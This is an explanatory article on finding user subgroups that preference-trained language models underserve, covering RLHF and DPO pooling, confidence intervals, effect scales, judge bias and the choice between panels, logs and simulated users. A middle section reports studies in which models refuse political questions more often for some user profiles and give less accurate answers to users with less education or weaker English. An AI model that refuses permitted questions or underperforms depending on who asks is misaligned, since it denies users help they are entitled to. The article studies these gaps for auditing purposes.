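# Detecting User Subgroups That Preference-Trained Models Underserve

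## Why a model trained on average preferences can fail some users

Developers first train a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then tune it so that its answers suit the people who use it. A common form of tuning is preference training, in which raters pick the better of two responses to the same request and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses of the kind raters pick. Because this method pools all the raters' judgments, the tuned model can please users on average and still serve some kinds of users badly.

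A subgroup audit is a search for those users. A subgroup is a set of users who share traits they had before they saw the model's response, such as age, first language or level of education. The auditor measures how well the model serves each subgroup and tries to distinguish real gaps from those that chance produces in any small sample. Most tools for this come from clinical trials and statistical work on effects that vary from person to person.

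### From comparisons to a tuned model

The best-known version of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much a rater would like the response. Finally, the team tuned the language model to produce responses with high scores. The contractors preferred the output of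 a small InstructGPT to that of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

Preference training asks people to compare responses instead of writing ideal ones, partly because writing is slow and expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to write down, while most people can say which of two responses they like better. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. Given a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is, the rater preferred a response that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over one that said only "Jacob Zuma".

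To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability that a rater picks response A over response B to the difference between their scores, written r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability of picking A is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The difference in scores equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of picking A to the probability of picking B. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a score has no meaning on its own. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced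 by one that outputs a number, so it can also score responses that no rater saw.

In the last step, developers maximize the average score from the reward model minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Without the penalty, a language model tuned hard enough will drift toward text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. A weight, usually written β, sets how much the penalty counts.

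Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches a similar end by a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known property of the RLHF objective. Its best solution takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by e^(score/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this gives the score in terms of the two language models:

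score = β × log(tuned probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the prompt term, because both responses answer the same prompt. The result contains only the language model's own probabilities, so the developer can fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still pools raters, however. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and still contains no theory of whose preferences count.

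Preference training is now one of several training stages. Developers often skip it when they train models for reasoning or agent work, where a program can check the result, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after the first stage of training. The preferences also don't always come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a DPO stage for the open model OLMo 3 that included 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote every "preferred" response and a much smaller one wrote every "rejected" response. No human raters disagreed over those pairs, so averaging across raters cannot explain any gap they produce in how well the model serves different users. However, always preferring the larger model's response may still suit some users better than others.

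### Two groups and one score

Standard preference training treats raters as interchangeable. If two of them disagree, the fitting procedure treats the disagreement as noise around a shared truth. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that when people really want different things, fitting a reward model is also a way of combining conflicting preferences into a collective one, somewhat like holding an election without discussing the voting rule.

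A small example shows what the rule does. Suppose that A is a short, confident answer and B a longer one that explains its terms. Four fifths of users prefer A with probability 0.9. The remaining fifth, perhaps people new to the subject, prefer A with probability 0.2. If the raters mirror the users, the share of comparisons that A wins is the weighted sum of the two groups' preferences, which is how Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled preference:

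0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

A single reward model is fitted only to the pooled 0.76 preference for A. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the difference in reward as the log-odds of the observed preference, which here is log(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15 in favor of A. Separate reward models would have favored A by 2.20 for the majority and B by 1.39 for the minority. The pooled figure understates the majority's preference for A and has the wrong sign for the minority. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of raters would not help, because a model that fit them perfectly would still predict 0.76.

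Tuning then widens A's lead over B. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the best solution with β at 1 gives A 76% of the time, matching the pooled preference. With β at one third, a lighter penalty, it gives A about 97% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that, in general, strong tuning can turn a modest difference in reward into a near-certain choice.

In the extreme case, the tuned model always gives A. We can compare this with a coin flip between the two responses, counting a user as satisfied when they get the response they would have picked.

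| | Share of users | Satisfied, coin flip | Satisfied, always A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| Minority | 20% | 50% | 20% | −30 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 76% | +26 points |

A developer who looks only at the bottom row sees a large improvement. One user in five got a worse product.

If the model must give everyone the same response, A is the better choice on average, because it satisfies 76% of users and B would satisfy only 24%, so choosing A is not a malfunction. The pooled preference would favor B only if the minority supplied more than four sevenths of the comparisons, about 57%. But a model that could tell the two groups apart, by asking a question or from the context, could give A to the majority and B to the minority, which would satisfy 88% of users overall. The 12-point gain would come entirely from the minority, whose satisfaction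 would rise from 20% to 80%. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for any model tuned to one reward, and show that the shortfall grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and its weight in the data shrinks.

### Other routes to the same result

A model can also fail a group that supplies too few raters for training to fit its judgments. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) tuned a small model with DPO on two datasets and found that it tended to favor the responses people had picked by a smaller margin when those people came from education levels with few raters. This problem may be common, since raters are expensive and, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), relatively few datasets draw on a suitably representative or diverse pool.

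The way users write can also matter. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models. On average, the models were 4 percentage points less accurate at identifying the preferred response when software had translated the texts into African American Language. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

Cues about the user can also trigger refusals. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models the same political survey questions with short invented user profiles. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the time when the profile was conservative and 16.2% when it was liberal, while no profile trait changed GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate by as much as 5 points. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) documented less accurate answers for users with less education or weaker English,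 though the models it tested are now old. These refusals and errors may not come from preference training, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that their design does not isolate the cause.

### How sure is a win rate?

The usual measure of success in this field is the win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one model's response to another's. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. The margin is included because another batch of comparisons would have produced a slightly different number.

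Suppose 400 users each compare a new model with an old one, and 224 prefer the new one, a win rate of 56%. Its standard error is the typical distance between the win rate in a sample of this size and the win rate among all users. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or about 2.5 percentage points here. Halving it takes four times as many users.

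A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the estimate, here from 51% to 61%. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true win rate. The InstructGPT figure is also a 95% interval, and its margin of 3 points either way implies a standard error of about 1.5 points.

If users like the two models equally, the true win rate is 50%. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as far from 50% as the observed one. For 224 wins out of 400, it is about 0.02. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A tester who follows this rule when comparing two equally good models will report a difference about one time in twenty.

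People misread these numbers so often that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) devoted a guide to the misinterpretations, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equally good, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that they are. A significant difference can also be unimportant. With 40,000 comparisons, a win rate of 51% would easily pass the 5% test, but the new model would still lose 49 of every 100 comparisons. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that readers make fewer mistakes when given an estimate and an interval than when told only whether a result is significant, although many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

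These problems are worse in a subgroup because it has fewer users. Suppose 50 of the 400 users speak English as a second language, and 28 of them prefer the new model. That is 56%, the same as the overall rate, but the interval runs from 42% to 70%, and the p-value is about 0.48. If an auditor reported a "significant" improvement for users in general but not for second-language speakers, that contrast would reflect only the sample sizes. Testing whether the two groups differ requires a separate test, called an interaction test.

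### What clinical trials have to teach

Medicine has the same problem. A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a new drug or a comparison treatment, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups estimates the drug's average effect. A doctor wants to know whether that average holds for a particular patient, who may be eighty years old or have failing kidneys. Trials usually enroll enough people to measure the average but far fewer of any one kind, so estimates for one kind of patient have wide intervals, as they did for the 50 second-language speakers above.

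Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formalize the parallel with medical treatment. In their account, the prompt and the two responses are the treatment, the rater is the patient, and the rater's choice is the outcome. The average effect of a response can hide effects that differ widely between subgroups, so a model tuned to the average may give some subgroups the wrong responses.

The comparison with clinical trials is imperfect because trial patients are assigned their treatment at random, while chatbot users write their own prompts and so choose part of theirs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like such answers. A developer who studied those ratings might conclude that all users like jargon. An auditor can remove much of the problem by randomly assigning the prompts and responses each person rates.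 Where that is impossible, the auditor has to compare people who share the relevant trait, experts with experts and laypeople with laypeople.

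## Deciding what counts as underserved

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model and measures how often users get the help they wanted. In group A the success rate rises from 60% to 80%, and in group B it rises from 40% to 62%. Whether group B counts as underserved depends on what the auditor wants to know.

The model's failure rate for group B, 38%, measures how well it serves those users. The level gap measures how far group B trails group A, and it fell from 20 points with the old version to 18 with the new one. Group B gained 22 points from the change, 2 more than group A. Reporting only the gains would make the release look like good news for group B, while reporting only the new success rates would not show that the gap had narrowed.

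Studies often answer only one of these questions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used DPO to align models with each of several demographic groups, using the same training budget for each, and compared the gains. Democrats gained more than Republicans and women more than men on all four starting models, while differences by education and income were too uncertain to show which groups gained more. A group can gain less because the model already matched it better before tuning, so these results do not show which group the tuned models match best.

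### The gain as a causal effect

To measure a gain, the auditor has to compare what happens to users under one version with what would have happened to the same users under the other. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a user would have with the new version, and Y(0) is the outcome that user would have with the old one. The average gain among users with traits x is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

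CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

E stands for the average over users who have the traits listed after the bar. If Y is 1 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails, the CATE is 0.20 for group A and 0.22 for group B. A user with a real question normally gets an answer from only one version, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. The auditor can still estimate each group's CATE by assigning versions to users at random and comparing success rates within the group.

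The auditor must also specify which two versions to compare. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) uses this notation for almost any change a developer makes, from the training data to the instructions in a prompt. Comparing a base model with its preference-trained version measures how preference training affected each group, while comparing an old release with a new one measures the effect of the whole update. A release usually changes several things at once, so a group's loss between releases may have nothing to do with preference training.

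Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the same idea to preferences. The quantity to estimate is E[L(x; y, y′) | C = c], where L is 1 if a user prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. This is the win rate of y over y′ among users with traits c. Estimating it from ratings requires, among other things, that every kind of rater has some chance of seeing every kind of prompt and response. In one of their experiments, half the labels judged responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When each standard appeared only with its own kind of prompt, three reward models trained on the data predicted choices on the other kind with just under 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

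An auditor runs into the same problem if one group never asks for help with code, because the data then contain no evidence of how well the model would help that group with code. The auditor can measure the level gap on each group's own prompts or on a shared set. Using each group's own prompts captures what users actually experience, including the effect of some users asking harder questions. A shared set lets the auditor compare groups on the same requests, but it may include requests that one group would never make.

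### Who gained more depends on the scale

Group B gained more than group A in percentage points. Other common measures of the same four success rates give a different answer:

| Measure of the gain | Group A | Group B | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New success rate minus old | 20 points | 22 points | B |
| New success rate divided by old | 1.33 | 1.55 | B |
| New failure rate divided by old | 0.50 | 0.63 | A |
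| New odds of success divided by old | 2.67 | 2.45 | A |

The odds of success are the number of successes per failure. They rose from 1.5 to 4 in group A and from 0.67 to 1.63 in group B. The odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old odds.

The level gap has the same ambiguity. Group B's success rate was 67% of group A's and is now 78%, so the gap shrank by that measure, but its failure rate was 1.5 times group A's and is now 1.9 times, so the gap in failure rates grew. Health inequality researchers know this problem well. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* compared regions within 92 countries on the share of children with three doses of a vaccine and the share with none. Regional inequality was generally larger for the three-dose share in absolute terms, but larger for the no-dose share in relative terms.

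Such disagreement is common. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if both a user's group and the model version affect the outcome, the effect of the version must differ between groups on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. An auditor who picks the scale after seeing the results can therefore nearly always report that one group gained more. The direction of a change within one group is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the scale. If group B's success rate had fallen, every row of the table would show a loss.

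For most decisions about a product, percentage points are the best default because they convert directly into numbers of people. Per thousand users, the release helped a net 220 in group B and 200 in group A. Points also average across groups. If the two groups are the same size, overall success rises from 50% to 71%, and the 21-point gain is the average of 20 and 22. Odds ratios don't average this way. The overall odds ratio is 2.45, the same as group B's, even though group A's is higher. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) proves more generally that, of the usual measures, only the difference in rates separates the effect of a treatment from the level people started at.

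Odds ratios are more useful when groups start near 0% or 100%. A group at 95% can gain at most 5 points, but a rise to 98% multiplies its odds by 2.6, about as much as group A's rise did. Odds ratios also match the Bradley–Terry formula, which works in log-odds. Ratios of failure rates suit rare and serious failures, such as dangerous medical advice, where a fall from 2% to 1% matters more than one point suggests. But when failures are this rare, a few cases can change the ratio a lot.

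*Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) noted that researchers had not agreed on which kind of measure is most meaningful. The choice is partly a value judgment about what equality requires, so more data will not settle it. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* reports that reviews typically recommend giving both absolute and relative figures. An auditor can easily go further by publishing all four success rates, so that readers can compute any measure they like, and by naming the main measure before looking at the data.

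### The missing zero in pairwise data

Many audits lack success rates and rely only on choices between pairs of responses. These choices cannot reveal a group that every model serves badly.

Suppose three models have true qualities of 3, 2 and 1 for group A and 0, −1 and −2 for group B on the Bradley–Terry scale. Every model serves group B worse. But the formula uses only differences between scores, so in both groups the best model beats the second-best about 73% of the time, and the two groups' choices look the same.

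Software that fits the scores must choose a zero point. One convention makes the models' scores sum to zero, which gives 1, 0 and −1 in both groups. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a public ranking of chatbots, instead fixes one model, Llama 4 Maverick, at 1000. If an auditor fitted the scores separately for each group, that model would get 1000 in every group, even one whose users find it useless. Win rates have the same limit. Every win for one model is a loss for another, so if all pairs meet equally often, the models' average win rate is 50% in every group.

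A lower score in group B than in group A therefore means that group B likes the model less, relative to its rivals, than group A does. Studies that rank models within demographic groups, such as HUMAINE, can show this, which helps in choosing a model for group B. But such a ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough.

Pairwise data are more informative about gains, since users can compare the new version with the old one directly. But a win rate measures how often users prefer the new version, not how strongly. Suppose nine users in ten pick the new version 58% of the time, and the tenth picks it 2% of the time. The new version wins 52.4% of comparisons. On the Bradley–Terry scale, it leads by 0.32 for each of the nine and trails by 3.89 for the tenth, so its average lead is −0.10. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026)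 cites a proof that one comparison per user is not enough to recover the average benefit, and studies how many repeated comparisons are needed.

A zero point shared by both groups has to come from outside the preference comparisons. Task success can supply one, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on who asked for it. So can refusals and ratings of each response on a fixed scale. A fixed reference answer works if the auditor has other evidence that it serves both groups equally well. Without that evidence, "better than the reference" may be a higher standard in one group than in the other.

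Some platforms already collect a usable signal, a vote that both answers are bad. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models, offers this option. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, treat the vote as a sign that even the better answer fell below the lowest quality the voter would accept. Such votes made up 17% of about 1.8 million cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Rankings tend to discard this information. Scale AI, for example, also lets users choose "both good" or "both bad", but its ranking formula only accepts a win, a loss or a tie.

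Thresholds for calling an answer bad vary between groups and over time. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for pairs of models that had not changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, which suggests that voters had become harder to please. The rise was about 1.5 points a month for Japanese prompts and 3.75 for Korean ones, so a gap between the two languages could open without any change in the models. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers. An auditor comparing heavy chatbot users with newcomers could easily mistake the heavy users' stricter standards for worse service.

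Groups of raters can also differ in how they use the other options. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that judge responses, human raters called 2% of Hindi pairs and 33.5% of Urdu pairs a tie on overall quality.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift over time by subtracting the monthly change in votes on other unchanged models, which cut the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An auditor could make a similar adjustment for groups by having every group rate the same saved answers, but this assumes that those answers serve the groups equally well. Using answers with known errors makes that assumption easier to defend, because any user should mark them down.

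### Choosing an outcome

No single outcome covers everything users need, and each can distort a comparison between groups in its own way.

| Outcome | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is correct | It ignores whether the user could understand or use the answer |
| Refusal rate | Whether the model answered at all | Some refusals are right, and groups ask for different things |
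| User rating | Whether the user was satisfied | Groups differ in strictness, and users may miss errors |
| Judge score | Another model's estimate of quality | The judge may treat one group's language differently |
| Pairwise preference | Which of two responses the user picked | It has no common zero |

Even experts' preferences can differ from other measures of quality. For *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues collected 26,804 blind comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated responses for harmlessness and accuracy. The model with the highest preference score, an open model from OpenAI, failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings. Llama 3.3, near the bottom on preference, failed in 6.8%. The models were not all tested on the same cases, so these figures are a poor guide to which one is safer, but they show that a high preference score can coexist with frequent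 failures. An auditor who tracked only preference would have missed that the failures clustered by specialty. Of the responses about heart tracings, 89.9% failed on harmlessness or accuracy, while general surgery had almost no failures.

Judge scores need the most care. A judge is a language model that grades responses in place of a person, and auditors like judges because they are cheap. If a judge's average error differs between groups, it changes the gap that the auditor sees:

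observed gap = true gap + (judge's error for group A − judge's error for group B)

Suppose the model serves English and Hindi speakers equally well, but the judge scores Hindi responses half a point too low on a five-point scale. The audit will report a half-point gap that does not exist. If the judge instead scores Hindi responses half a point too high, the audit will miss a real gap of the same size.

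Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found errors of this size in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, which gave eight judges and reward models the same content in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges' average scores differed across languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher. With the same passing mark for all languages, one reward model accepted 23% of safety-related responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

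Developers usually validate judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response known to be better. This check would have missed the problem, because adding half a point to every Hindi score doesn't change which of two Hindi responses scores higher.

An auditor cannot assume the direction of the error either. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to languages with less text. Its own experiments instead found differences in accuracy. Judges choosing between a right and a wrong answer in the same language did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges were close to guessing.

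These two faults affect gains differently. A constant shift in scores cancels when the auditor subtracts the old version's average from the new one's, so the measured gain can be accurate even when the measured gap in levels is not. The shift will not cancel if the new version changes what the judge reacts to, for example by replying in Hindi where the old one replied in English. Low accuracy does not cancel. If users in both groups prefer the new version 70% of the time, a judge that is right 90% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second will produce win rates of 66% and 54%, and the second group will seem to have gained much less. Reward models that lose accuracy on a dialect, as in the study of African American Language described earlier, would distort an audit in the same way.

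Without any unbiased human labels, collecting more judge scores only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number, as Frauen and colleagues point out. The auditor therefore needs human ratings from every group, at least for a sample of responses. *BabelJudge* (2026) offers a cheaper check on accuracy. It takes a good reference answer in each language, damages it in a controlled way, and tests whether the judge prefers the original whichever comes first. This too is a pairwise test, so it can miss a shift that affects all of the judge's scores in one language. To look for such a shift, the auditor should also have the judge score translations of the same answers.

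### Taste and failure

Even a perfectly measured difference in preferences may only reflect taste. If older users like formal answers and younger users like casual ones, a casual model will score worse with older users while giving them the same information. A wrong answer, a needless refusal or an explanation the user cannot follow is a failure of service. Many cases fall between the two. For example, *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) estimates how sensitive users in the PRISM dataset were to insults, profanity and other toxic language from the responses they rated down. Sensitivity varied widely, but a low rating alone cannot show whether a response hurt someone or merely struck them as rude. The paper describes its estimates as a proxy and warns against reading them as a definitive account of harm.

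Developers have good reason to count unmet preferences as harm. Preference training measures success by people's choices, so a developer who cites an average win rate as proof of progress cannot easily dismiss a minority's losses as a matter of taste. An average can also hide failures in every group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large, prefer an option. A model that reverses the two figures matches the overall 50% exactly but misrepresents both groups. Users also often know things about their needs that no benchmark records. For example, a beginner may prefer a longer answer because the short one is useless to them.

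However, people's choices also respond to features that may do them no good. In Scale AI's data, a response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) longer than its rival, and 20% when it was that much shorter. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than safety and accuracy did. Giving a group more of what it picks could therefore leave it with worse answers. People's standards also rise as models improve, so the number of unmet preferences can grow while the service stays the same. Finally, any single response will disappoint someone, so if every disappointment counts as harm, every group is underserved in some way and the label no longer helps a developer decide what to fix.

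A sensible rule is to report a gap in preferences as just that, and to call it a failure of service only when a second measure also shows worse results for the group, such as more errors, more abandoned tasks or more responses that the group rates as unacceptable. It also matters how easy the gap is to fix. In the earlier example of short and long answers, asking users which they wanted would have helped the minority without harming the majority. A developer who declines such an easy fix cannot plausibly attribute the minority's dissatisfaction to taste.

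## Choosing whose responses to study: panels, chat logs and simulated users

After choosing an outcome, an auditor can measure it using a recruited panel, chat logs or simulated users. Panel members agree to rate responses and describe themselves. Chat logs record real conversations, sometimes with users' votes. A simulated user is a written profile or an altered prompt that stands in for a person with given traits.

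| Source | What it can measure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited panel | How people with known traits judge particular responses | People who don't join panels, and the requests they would make |
| Chat logs | How well the model does in real use | Users who left, and most users' traits |
| Simulated users | How the model's answers change with a cue about the user | Whether real users give such cues, and what they think of the answers |

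### Panels with known traits

PRISM, the dataset behind several of the studies described so far, was probably the first to link preference ratings to detailed surveys of the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. In late 2023, participants answered questions about their age, education, religion, English proficiency and other traits, then talked with 21 models about topics they chose and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They were born in 75 countries but were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. The models are now obsolete, so PRISM is mainly useful for studying people's preferences and trying out methods.

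*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. The dataset's best feature for an auditor is that at least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each PRISM prompt had a single rater.

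A panel can only reveal preferences among the responses it sees. Zhang and colleagues checked how often a set of four responses, generated in the usual way, included at least one that reflected traditional values. On average across models, 15% of sets did. The share rose to 60% when they asked a model to write all four responses at once with diverse values, the approach they then used for Community Alignment. If every response is secular, a religious user can only pick the least bad one, and the data won't show that this user wanted something else.

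### Who is missing

People who join a panel and finish its tasks may differ from those who don't. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid people to put questions to ChatGPT or Gemini through their own accounts. Of the 1,606 who started, only 800 finished. Some who quit were reluctant to create or log in to an account, and others were frustrated by how slow the chatbot was. Losing the frustrated users is a problem for an audit because theirs are the responses it most needs.

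Weighting can partly correct an unrepresentative panel. If a panel has too few older people, the auditor can correct the age mix by counting each of them more heavily. But if the older people who join online panels are unusually comfortable with computers, the weighted panel will still underrepresent those who aren't.

Logs have a similar problem, because badly served users tend to leave. Suppose 1,000 new users from each of two groups try a model, and it meets the needs of 800 in group A and 500 in group B. The next month, 90% of the users it served well come back, along with 30% of the others. If the model serves each returning user exactly as before, the success rate in that month's log will be 92% for group A (720 of 780 users) and 75% for group B (450 of 600). The gap will have shrunk from 30 points to 17 without any improvement in the model.

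The same process can make a harmful update look good, because average satisfaction may rise among the remaining users if the update drives away those it serves worst. An auditor can guard against this by following everyone who started in the same month and treating departure as an outcome. But logs don't include people who never tried the model, so only a survey of the wider population can reach them.

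### Missing and guessed traits

Most chat logs don't record who the user was. Kirk and colleagues mention OpenConvos, a collection of conversations whose contributors can choose to give their demographics, but people who volunteer this information may not be typical. Auditors who lack it often guess it from names, locations or writing style.

Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make gaps look smaller. If the true success rates are 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and software guesses the group correctly for 80% of the people in each, the result depends heavily on the size of the groups:

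| Group B's share of users | Success rate, labeled A | Success rate, labeled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| 10% | 79% | 74% | 6 points |

In the second row, more than two thirds of the users labeled B actually belong to group A. Guessed labels therefore distort estimates most for small groups, which are often the groups auditors care about most. If some users report their own traits, the auditor can measure how often the software mislabels people and correct the estimate.

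That correction works only if the labeling errors are unrelated to how well the model serves a user, and guesses based on writing often fail this condition. Software that identifies second-language speakers by their writing mistakes will label the fluent ones as native speakers. The people left in the "second-language" group are those whose prompts are hardest to follow, so the gap may look larger than it is for second-language speakers as a whole.

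### Groups ask different questions

A difference in success rates may come from what people ask, even if the labels are perfect. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort most of PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether people's traits predicted their topics. About 11% of the associations were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people. They warn that such differences can distort comparisons of models. In their hypothetical example, men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, so men seem to dislike GPT-4.

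The usual remedy is to match prompts by comparing the groups on the same mix of requests. In the table below, the model answers 90% of cooking questions and 50% of questions about immigration forms well, whoever asks.

| | Group A: prompts | Group A: success | Group B: prompts | Group B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 800 | 90% | 300 | 90% |
| Immigration forms | 200 | 50% | 700 | 50% |
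| All prompts as asked | 1,000 | 82% | 1,000 | 62% |
| Equal weight to each topic | | 70% | | 70% |

Group B trails by 20 points on the prompts people actually sent, and by nothing once both groups have the same mix.

Whether the 20 points should still count depends on why the model does badly on the second topic. If that topic were whether a share price will rise tomorrow, no model could do much better than 50%, and the gap would only show that group B asks more unanswerable questions. But questions about immigration forms have right answers, so if the model is bad at them because the developer collected few comparisons on the subject, group B is underserved and matching has removed the evidence. The auditor should publish both figures and the success rate for each topic, so readers can see which explanation applies.

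Matching on wording is riskier than matching on topic. Some second-language speakers phrase requests in ways that a model misreads, and an auditor who compares only identically worded prompts will miss this problem, which may be the service's main fault. Matching on later turns of a conversation is also unreliable, because they depend on earlier answers. A user who gets a confusing reply asks a follow-up question that a better-served user would not need.

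Community Alignment's shared prompts remove most of the confounding by topic, since everyone judges the same responses to the same request. Ten raters per prompt is too few to compare groups on any one prompt, so the auditor calculates the difference between groups on each prompt and averages those differences over many prompts. PRISM allows a similar comparison on a small scale. Kirk and colleagues found seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had all asked whether God exists, and report that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same.

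Logs can also give good evidence about which kinds of response work for a group. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) addresses the problem in the earlier example of medical experts and jargon, where the people who receive one kind of response also ask different things. Because chatbots write with some randomness, the same prompt could have produced a different response, which makes each exchange a small experiment. The developer records a response that the user could have received but didn't, along with the relative probability of the two responses. Analysts can then estimate the effect of, for example, more factual responses without measuring everything that distinguishes one user from another. The estimate includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies facts in the model's writing, such as a drier tone.

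### What simulated users can show

With simulated users, the auditor can send the same question many times and change only the information about the person asking. Any difference in the answers beyond the usual variation between runs must come from that change. Panels and chat logs don't offer this much control, and the method is inexpensive.

Some researchers go further and have a language model play the user and rate the responses, which is much less reliable. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found that four models, used as judges of personalized research reports, predicted real users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common verdict. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that simulated people reproduced survey answers about equally well across gender and age groups, but did worst for respondents whose answers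 were uncommon. A panel of simulated raters could therefore easily miss the unusual users an audit is meant to find.

### A test with written biographies

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, reports the best-known experiment with simulated users. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They ran every condition four times on three 2024 models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small open model Llama 3-8B.

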